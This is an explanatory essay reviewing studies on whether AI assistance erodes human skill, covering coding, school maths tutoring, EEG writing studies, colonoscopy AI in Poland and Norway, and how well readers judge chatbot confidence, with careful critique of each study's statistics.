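A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents. Of the 124 people in the final sample, 42 had no button for requesting a clue. Each request cost 43 others a tenth of a point (1.5 cents) and the remaining 39 almost twice that (2.7 cents). People made an average of 6.67 requests at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher one.

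Wu and colleagues measured performance as the number of objects a person placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. Every group improved, but people seemed to learn less when the help was more tempting, as those who fear that offloading erodes skill would predict.

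The statistical evidence for this is weak. Wu and colleagues tested whether the gain was smaller with cheap help than with none, using a one-sided test at the 10 percent level. A one-sided test counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected, and at the 10 percent level, chance alone produces a positive result one time in ten when there is no real effect. Most psychologists use a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which would give this result a p-value of about 0.2, well above the 0.05 cutoff.

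Final accuracy didn't differ between the groups, but speed did. In the last round, people who had been offered cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for those who had never had help, a statistically significant difference. Some objects carried visual markers that went with particular positions, so anyone who noticed the pattern could solve later puzzles faster. People who could buy positions for 1.5 cents each had less reason to look for patterns, which may explain why they were slower. But people who had been offered expensive help averaged only 87 seconds, so more help didn't always mean slower work afterwards.

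Wu and colleagues also asked whether what matters is how often people get help or how long they think first. For each puzzle, they calculated the share of the time that a player spent working before the first request. Someone who works for three minutes on a four-minute puzzle before clicking the button has a share of 0.75, and someone who never clicks has a share of 1. They then estimated each player's underlying skill from accuracy and speed together, and modelled how it changed:

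change in skill = a + b × starting skill + c × share of time working alone + noise

The estimate for c was 0.125, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246. People who worked alone for longer improved more, but the interval barely excludes zero. In the model, one extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent less time per puzzle between two otherwise average players. When Wu and colleagues replaced the share of time with the number of requests, the estimate was very close to zero. So in this experiment, a player who struggled for a while and then asked for three clues seems to have lost less than one who immediately asked for a single clue.

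This finding has the same weakness as the comparison of answers and hints. The experiment set the price of help at random, but players chose how long to think before buying it, and patient people may both think longer and learn more. Also, 75 of the 124 players never asked for help, including 42 who had no help button, so all 75 had a share of 1. Wu and colleagues say their estimate describes only an association.

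Wu and colleagues used people's scores from the middle round to predict their scores in the last round. The predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for those who hadn't. A manager who judges a new analyst by work done with a chatbot will probably overestimate how well the analyst works without one.

### Learning a new tool on the job

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested software developers on a task closer to their work than fractions or logic puzzles. The 52 participants, mostly junior, had used the programming language Python at least once a week for over a year. None knew Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Each had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if they asked. According to Engineer's Codex,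 a newsletter for programmers, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the developers without it had web search and documentation.

Then everybody took a quiz on Trio without AI. A summary published by the AI company Anthropic gives average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others, with a Cohen's d of 0.74 and a p-value of 0.01. Anthropic describes the AI group's score as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. The gap may be slightly smaller, since Anthropic's own chart puts the other group at about 65 percent. Engineer's Codex gives a similar difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code.

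The AI group finished in roughly 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the group without AI, but the difference was not significant. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time it saved them. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, complains that readers treat the study as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The study doesn't show that AI made people slower on average. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a skill either, only that the AI group learned less of something new.

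Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, including mistakes about the Trio concepts that the quiz covered. Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing errors taught those developers how to find them, which fits the large gap on questions about finding errors. Their explanation matches the Bjorks' argument about useful difficulties, here in an office job.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

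| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
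| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 |

Each row covers only a few developers, and the 86 percent is the average of two people, yet people have quoted this kind of table as advice on how to use AI. The developers also chose how to work, so the four who had the assistant fix everything may have been struggling from the start. They took 31 minutes, longer than the average developer without AI. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI and finished slightly sooner, which is encouraging but could easily be chance.

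The instructions may have made the gap bigger. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also encouraged them to work as fast as possible. These instructions aren't unrealistic, since developers with deadlines face similar pressure at work. But someone with a free afternoon to learn Trio might use the assistant quite differently.

Programming tools have also changed since GPT-4o. Many developers now use coding agents, which can write, run and correct code with little supervision. *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026) found that such agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. Shen and Tamkin also found harm to understanding, but the older assistant they tested brought no significant gain in speed.

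### What brain signals can show

The best-known study of this kind provides the weakest evidence on skill. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays over four months while wearing electrodes on their heads. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that most were students at five universities around Boston and that they had 20 minutes for each essay, on topics from the SAT, an American university entrance test. One group of 18 used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, another used a search engine and a third had no tools. After three sessions, 18 people returned for a fourth, in which those from the ChatGPT group wrote unaided and those from the group without tools used ChatGPT.

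The electrodes record small changes in voltage on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). From these recordings, Kosmyna and colleagues calculated connectivity, which is roughly how strongly the signals at different electrodes are statistically linked. They report that connectivity was strongest in people without tools, weaker in people with a search engine and weakest in people with ChatGPT. In the fourth session, the ChatGPT users wrote without tools but still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency ranges, which the team interprets as "under-engagement". They call the downside that builds up in this way "cognitive debt".

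EEG can show that people's brain activity was different while they wrote with ChatGPT. That is expected, because asking for an essay and editing it is a different task from writing one, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT damaged their abilities. To show lost skill, the study would need to find worse essays or worse reasoning after the tool was gone, compared with people of similar ability and practice.

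A critique by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), researchers in Vienna and Dresden, goes further into the study's method. The study counts "significant connections", meaning links between electrodes that were stronger in one group than in another. This count doesn't measure the absolute strength of the links, so a group with fewer significant connections doesn't necessarily have less brain activity. Lower connectivity could also come from a change of strategy, shifts in attention or lack of motivation. The pattern is also less consistent than the headline result suggests, because the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools in one frequency range.

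The study by Kosmyna and colleagues was also small, with 54 participants and only 18 in the session in which people lost the chatbot. Stanković and colleagues calculate that this design needs about 159 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the less demanding and more common target of 80 percent would take roughly 100. Kosmyna's team also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how it chose the tests or corrected for their number. At the 5 percent level, chance alone should produce about 50 significant results in 1,000 tests.

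The fourth session has a more basic flaw. People from the ChatGPT group were writing alone for the first time in the study, while the group without tools had already written three essays that way. Any difference between them could come from that practice. The session also repeated topics people had already written about, so familiarity could have affected the results. Stanković and colleagues recommend adding people who keep the same tool while writing on a familiar topic.

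The most striking behavioural result came from asking people to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. According to *Seriously?*, a blog post that reproduces the paper's figures, 15 of 18 people in the ChatGPT group failed, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Even with small groups, that gap is too big to put down to chance. But it mainly shows that people remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they pasted in. The search group used a tool and quoted as well as the group without one, which doesn't fit the idea that cognitive debt grows with outside help. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. One page reports that people who had lost ChatGPT quoted more accurately than people who had just gained it, while the discussion reports the opposite.

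Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported in 2025 that outside scientists had urged caution from the start. The team asks readers of its project website to treat the conclusions as preliminary. It describes the study there as a reason to explore "any potential changes in learning skills", which is milder than the concerns about long-term educational implications in the abstract. The MIT Media Lab's page for Kosmyna and colleagues still listed the paper as a preprint in August 2026, more than a year after it appeared.

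### The next week

In all of these studies except Kosmyna's, people took the unaided test within minutes of losing their help. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days. Losing GPT-5 halfway through a task is more annoying than losing a list of tips, and annoyed people who are paid a flat rate may not try very hard. If that explains the gap, it could disappear within hours.

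A delay could also widen the gap. If the Bjorks are right that the benefits of harder practice often appear only later, the people who struggled through their fractions alone might be further ahead after a week than after a minute.

One experiment did test people again after a week, and it found that access to AI had improved their scores. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students randomly assigned to use AI got a GPT-4o account, and the others had Google and Wikipedia. On a test straight afterwards, without any help, the AI group got 6.3 percentage points more right, compared with a baseline of 56.3 percent, a gain of 0.25 standard deviations (the same scale as Cohen's d). On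 a longer test a week later, the advantage was 0.27 standard deviations.

The students' habits may explain much of the difference from Liu's results. Of those allowed to use AI, 44 percent used it to explain difficult ideas and only 16 percent used it to draft their answers. They spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information. Students also had a reason to learn the material, because every correct answer earned a ticket in a draw for $100 prizes. The tests asked what they knew about a topic, which a good explanation can teach, whereas fractions take practice, which people miss when a chatbot does the work.

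Contractor and Reyes report that students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often during the test, which could have inflated their scores. They also warn that their result doesn't mean AI improves learning overall, because students may use it elsewhere to avoid work. Other evidence on delayed tests is less favorable. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse later.

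None of these experiments followed adults who already had a skill, used a chatbot regularly for months and then had to manage without it. Kosmyna's came closest, but its participants wrote only three essays with ChatGPT before the session without it. So the experiments provide very little evidence about deskilling. They also can't show whether small losses add up, as the first mechanism Liu and colleagues propose implies, or whether people adjust. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a wider gap in the evidence. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups, while records of chatbot use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they can do alone.

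As of late 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated any of these experiments. Some gaps in the evidence would be cheap to fill. For example, researchers could invite the 585 people from the second fraction experiment back after a week to solve three new problems, which would cost about $2,000 at the original rate of pay.

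## Skill in schools, clinics and offices

Most experiments that test people after taking away their chatbot last about an hour and use volunteers with little at stake. Students and doctors use AI for months, and their grades or their patients' health depend on how well they do. The evidence from schools mostly agrees with the short experiments: students who get answers from a chatbot seem to learn less. In medicine, one study found that experienced doctors got worse at working without AI, but the study has serious weaknesses, and a later trial found no such loss. We know very little about how AI affects office workers' skills, because most of the evidence comes from questionnaires.

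### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

The best field experiment so far took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested two maths tutors built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 percent of the term's maths. In each one, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Students then practised on problems and finally sat an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

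The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, with brief instructions to tutor students and do as they asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions to give hints but never the full answer. Those instructions included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

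In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked GPT Base for the answer, it usually gave her one. GPT Tutor first asked to see her work. If she hadn't started, it was instructed to ask what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If she said the slope was 2, it was instructed to warn her that she couldn't read the slope off an equation in that form.

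An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores behind the published percentages. The scores in this table are out of 100, and those for the two GPT groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score, no help for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

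Compared with the textbook group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent and left exam scores practically unchanged. The textbook group averaged 32 points on the exam, so the 17 percent drop amounts to 5.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 10 points.

Students sat each exam minutes after practising, in the same session. The experiment used real classrooms and real grades, which makes it much more realistic than one that pays people to do fractions, but it is no better evidence of what students remember a month later. It also measured a failure to gain from practice, which doesn't show that anyone lost a skill.

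The result for GPT Tutor is only moderately good news. Its students did more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice but showed no advantage in the exam. The interval for the exam difference runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so a small loss is still possible. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the right answer and in not giving it to students, and we can't tell from the experiment which difference prevented the harm.

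Students' messages suggest that they used GPT Base mainly to copy answers. The most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked GPT Base this question ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores, but its errors of reasoning had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students copied answers without following the reasoning, because otherwise the faulty reasoning should have misled them in the exam too.

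In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss for practice problems on which GPT Base never made a mistake was 3.5 points (standard error 2.7), which isn't statistically significant. So the study can't establish that a chatbot that is always right would do the same damage. This matters because current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did. But students may be more tempted to copy from a more reliable chatbot, in which case the loss could be just as big.

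The school's grading may have encouraged copying. Practice scores counted towards students' final grades, so a student could raise her grade by pasting in an answer without learning anything. Students might have used GPT Base more sensibly if only the exam had counted.

Students with GPT Base did worse in the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better when they hadn't. People who found a page through Google misjudged their learning in much the same way. Teachers therefore can't rely on students to know whether a chatbot is helping them.

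The direction of the effect varies. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that access to an AI tutor raised 334 university students' test scores by 0.23 standard deviations (*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*).

### Word problems and graphs

The Turkish school had teachers and technicians in the room to make sure that students used only the assigned chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines what students do on their own, using 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. The records run from 2015 to 2025 and show how long students spent on each problem, but not whether they used AI, which the researchers had to infer.

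They compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem is much harder to hand over, because she has to read a plot and manipulate it on the ALEKS page. If students got quicker, or a new year group cared less about maths, the time spent on both kinds should fall. If students started pasting problems into chatbots, the time should fall only for word problems, and only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

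For each topic and each quarter of a year, the researchers modelled the average of the logarithm of study time:

average log time = topic + quarter + b × word problem × quarters since ChatGPT + noise

The topic term accounts for some topics taking longer than others, and the quarter term accounts for anything that affected both kinds of problem at once. "Word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, so b shows how fast the time on word problems fell relative to graph problems. For college students, b was −0.0284. Over 11 quarters this adds up to about −0.31, and e^−0.31 is about 0.73, a relative fall of 26.9 percent. If a word problem and a graph problem both used to take ten minutes, and the graph problem still does, the word problem would now take a little over seven.

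The fall was 31.3 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5, where pupils are about ten. This pattern makes sense if chatbots are the cause, since older students do more of their work unsupervised. Time on graph problems stayed stable in every age group.

Both headline figures come from the end of a fitted line, and the average fall over the whole period was smaller. When Rismanchian and colleagues assumed a single drop that stayed constant after ChatGPT's release, they got 10 percent for college and 14 percent for high school. That version fits the data less well, and students probably took up chatbots gradually, so the larger figures are a reasonable estimate for 2025. But they don't mean that students spent a quarter less time on word problems throughout the period since 2022.

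An average also can't show how many students changed their habits. If one student in five cut her time on word problems by 80 percent and the other four didn't change theirs, the study's method would give a fall of about 27 percent. A teacher would respond very differently if the whole class were working slightly faster.

To check whether chatbots were responsible, the researchers examined separate records from a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to maths courses. Some students take the test under supervision and others take it at home. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems at home fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems. Under supervision, there was no such drop. This difference is hard to explain unless students were getting outside help at home. However, there were no supervised homework sessions to compare,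 so the evidence from supervision is only indirect for the 27 and 31 percent figures.

### What happened to the answers

Whether students still know the material matters more than whether they save time on homework, since saving time isn't a harm in itself. Students usually take the placement test at home, practise on the platform and then retake the test. About one question in thirty is drawn at random, while the platform's software chooses most of the others to suit the student. The researchers used only the random questions, because a change in how the software chose the others could look like a change in what students knew.

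Over the 11 quarters, the odds of answering a word problem correctly on supervised tests fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems (odds ratio 0.75, 95 percent interval 0.56 to 0.98).

The 25 percent reduction is in the odds of a correct answer, so it doesn't mean a fall of 25 percentage points or a quarter fewer correct answers. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A student who gets 60 percent of questions right has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Three quarters of 1.5 is 1.125, which corresponds to a score of 1.125/2.125, or about 53 percent. The estimated loss is therefore 7 percentage points. At the ends of the interval, the new score would be about 46 percent or just under 60. For a student who started at 80 percent, the central estimate means a drop to 75.

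Although the study has millions of records, this estimate is based on only 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter. If we again assume a single constant drop, the odds ratio is 0.82, which takes a student from 60 to 55 percent, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

At home, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85 percent relative to graph problems, enough to raise a student's chance of a correct answer from 60 to about 74 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could have lowered scores under supervision while raising them at home. I don't think this follows, because the two changes could have different causes. The rise at home is good evidence that students used chatbots during the test, but it doesn't show why scores fell under supervision.

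If, for example, students became worse readers after the pandemic closed their schools, their supervised scores on word problems would fall, because word problems take more reading than graphs. At home, students could make up for this by using chatbots. The random questions go back only to the third quarter of 2020, so there is no baseline from before the pandemic. The researchers found no difference in trends before ChatGPT's release, but they could easily have missed one with a little over two years of sparse data. Colleges may also have changed which students they supervised once they began to worry about chatbots.

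The homework records and the placement test cover different students, as the paper states, so nobody can check whether a student who pasted in answers later failed test questions. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there. The finding is awkward for the company, because its software estimates what students know from their answers, but independent researchers should still check the result. I have considerable confidence in the reported change in study habits and much less in the estimated size of the learning loss.

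### A surprise test after 45 days

A randomised trial with a long delay before testing avoids some of these problems. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study either with access to ChatGPT or without it. According to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*, the students worked on an assignment about artificial intelligence and took a surprise test 45 days after receiving the assignment. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85.

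That 1.1-point gap, about 16 percent, is evidence that the losses in short experiments can outlast people's annoyance at losing the chatbot. It also fits the Bjorks' claim that easier study leaves weaker memories. A single score after 45 days can't show whether the ChatGPT group learned less to begin with or forgot faster.

The result appears to conflict with Contractor and Reyes's experiment, in which the advantage from AI lasted at least a week. Five more weeks of forgetting could explain the difference, as could the Middlebury students' prizes and study habits. A surprise test measures what students remember without revising. Students can revise for most university exams, so someone who used ChatGPT in October might catch up in January. But people at work often need things they learned weeks ago and never revised.

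### Colonoscopy in Poland

The students in these studies failed to learn something. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, so researchers have to study it in people who were already good at a task. The most cited study is about doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the patient's large intestine and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

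*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system from the medical equipment maker Olympus in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It isn't a language model, so it can't sound confident or give reasons when asked. The study is about what happens to a visual skill when a machine helps doctors look for growths, and it applies to writing or planning with a chatbot only by analogy.

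After the AI system was introduced, it was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared the 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with the 648 that doctors did without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had nearly 28 years of experience on average and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a drop within three months would be alarming if AI caused it.

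The study's main result is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time, so the evidence is weaker than its setting in a randomised trial suggests. The trial randomised whether each patient got AI once the centres had it, but not which doctors would start working with AI.

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients examined without AI were also slightly younger afterwards, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and only 15 percent of younger ones, so age matters a great deal. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those two groups. However, the later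 group contained more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a review of the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou concludes that differences between the patients probably still affect the result. She adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. The researchers therefore could not tell whether doctors were simply in more of a hurry. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warns against blaming AI alone.

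I find the detection rate with AI the most puzzling number in the paper. In the three months after the system was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent earlier without it, although the difference wasn't significant after adjustment. In randomised trials, such systems have raised the rate by about 8 points. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI couldn't make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the 6-point drop isn't deskilling.

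Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI, because working with it had made the doctors in the comparison group worse. That's possible, but it depends on the deskilling effect being real.

The drop also varied widely between centres, from about 12 points at one to 8, 4 and less than 1 at the others. The two centres with the biggest drops had started with the highest rates. A centre that has an unusually good three months by chance will tend to fall back whatever equipment it buys, and the researchers mention this possibility. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the change among the 14 men wasn't significant. There is no obvious reason a doctor's sex would explain this, so it may reflect a few individuals or one unusual centre.

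The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These cases were too few to rule out harm, but the data don't show that doctors missed serious disease.

### The trial in Norway

In a second team's study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their system, GI Genius, also marks suspected polyps on a screen. The team measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

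| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more with AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish result, because it could have missed a drop almost as big. For the experienced doctors, the interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored the AI, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

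On average, the less experienced group did their first colonoscopies without AI about 7 months into the study and their last ones about 24 months in. Trainees normally improve over such a period, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of the group did very few colonoscopies at the end, in one case only 14.

Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that could reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to AI pointing things out may look less carefully on a day when it is off, and recover once it is gone for good. That would be a lapse of attention, which is bad for the patient being examined but much easier to reverse than a lost skill. This explanation also fits the Bjorks' theory that experts quickly regain what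 they once learned well.

Other studies of endoscopists are more reassuring, but their evidence is not much stronger. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with such a system later performed better colonoscopies, but their retrospective study covered only six endoscopists.

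*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that AI has deskilled doctors, a study covering a few months in Poland.

### What office workers say about their thinking

No one seems to have published a similar test that measures professionals' unaided skill before and after months of using language models. The closest studies are short experiments with programmers, such as Shen and Tamkin's, which tested how well people learned something new. Claims about office workers therefore rely heavily on two surveys from 2025.

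Lee and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mostly handle information in their jobs. The workers described 936 times they had used generative AI at work, and reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort it had taken. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

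This survey measured how much effort people remembered making while they had the AI. It didn't test how well they could think without it, so reports of less effort don't show that their ability declined. Those reports may also be wrong, since the students with GPT Base in Turkey couldn't tell that they had learned less. The link with confidence could run in more than one direction. People may stop checking because they trust the AI, or they may trust it most on tasks where experience has taught them that checking isn't worth the trouble.

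The other survey, by Gerlich, covered 666 people of different ages and levels of education, and bears more directly on the claim that AI weakens thinking. It combined questionnaires with interviews. People who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking and did more cognitive offloading. Offloading statistically accounted for much of the link between AI use and lower scores, so it looks as though AI use leads to offloading, which then weakens thinking.

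But Gerlich asked about all three at the same time, so the results can't show whether the AI use came before the weaker thinking. Age also complicates the results, because younger participants depended more on AI and scored lower on critical thinking. They might have scored lower in 2015 too, before any of them had a chatbot.

Both surveys are still useful for deciding what to test. Lee's results suggest that a firm should worry most about employees who trust the AI a lot but have little confidence in themselves. A randomised trial could check whether those employees get worse at their jobs.

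Deskilling is hard to study in offices because few of them measure unaided performance. A hospital can count adenomas because doctors record every colonoscopy and a laboratory confirms what they found, but nobody keeps a similar record of how accurate market estimates are. The dishwasher company could start one cheaply by having each analyst estimate one market a year without a chatbot and later comparing the estimate with actual sales. If it started before giving chatbots to a randomly chosen half of the analysts, it would have better evidence on deskilling in offices than either survey provides.

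## Whether a confident tone makes people defer too much

The two-page reply about Poland recommends the new branch without hedging. It is also fluent, long and full of figures, and the dishwasher manager may regard the chatbot as an expert. What people call "tone" here covers four separate things: stated certainty, fluency, length and detail, and what the reader believes about the source. Any of them could make her drop her doubt about leasing. A developer can help by making the chatbot express uncertainty if the lack of hedging is the cause, but that won't help much if the cause is the table of competitors.

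Stated certainty is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can swap "definitely" for "possibly" and leave the rest of the answer alone. Length is harder to isolate because a longer answer usually contains more reasons. To test beliefs about the source, researchers have to put different labels on the same text, and few seem to have done so with chatbots. Nobody seems to have varied fluency alone. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several people thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". They could have been responding to smooth prose or to sensible content.

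### Measuring misplaced confidence

A reader is well calibrated if the answers she gives a 70 percent chance of being right turn out to be right about 70 percent of the time. The usual measure of how far she falls short is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by how confident she was, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

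expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (gap between average confidence and share right)

Here is an invented example in which she rates 100 answers from a chatbot.

| Her average confidence | Number of answers | Share the chatbot got right | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 70% | 20 points | 10 |
| 70% | 30 | 60% | 10 points | 3 |
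| 40% | 20 | 50% | 10 points | 2 |

The error is 15 points, or 0.15. She was too trusting in the first two rows and too suspicious in the last, but the formula ignores the direction of the gap, so all three rows add to the total.

A reader can have a low error and still be unable to spot mistakes. The chatbot got 63 of the 100 answers right, so a reader who gave every answer a 63 percent chance of being right would have an error of zero without knowing which answers were wrong. Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that she rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

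### What readers think a model knows

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, but users normally see only the text that follows. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

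In the first round, 122 people each read answers to 40 questions, with the models' unedited explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were multiple choice for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and short-answer trivia for GPT-4o mini. The team measured GPT-4o mini's confidence by asking it whether its own answer was true.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
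|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but hardly any of it reached the readers, who were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The study probably exaggerates how much people overestimate chatbots in general. The team chose questions spread evenly across levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63 percent of those shown to participants. Someone who reasonably expected the usual 85 percent would seem to overestimate the model badly. The harder questions don't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

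In a second round, with 179 new people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors (the AUC was 0.54 for the long ones and 0.57 for the nine-word ones). The long explanations also contained more reasons, so we can't tell whether people responded to the reasons or to the length.

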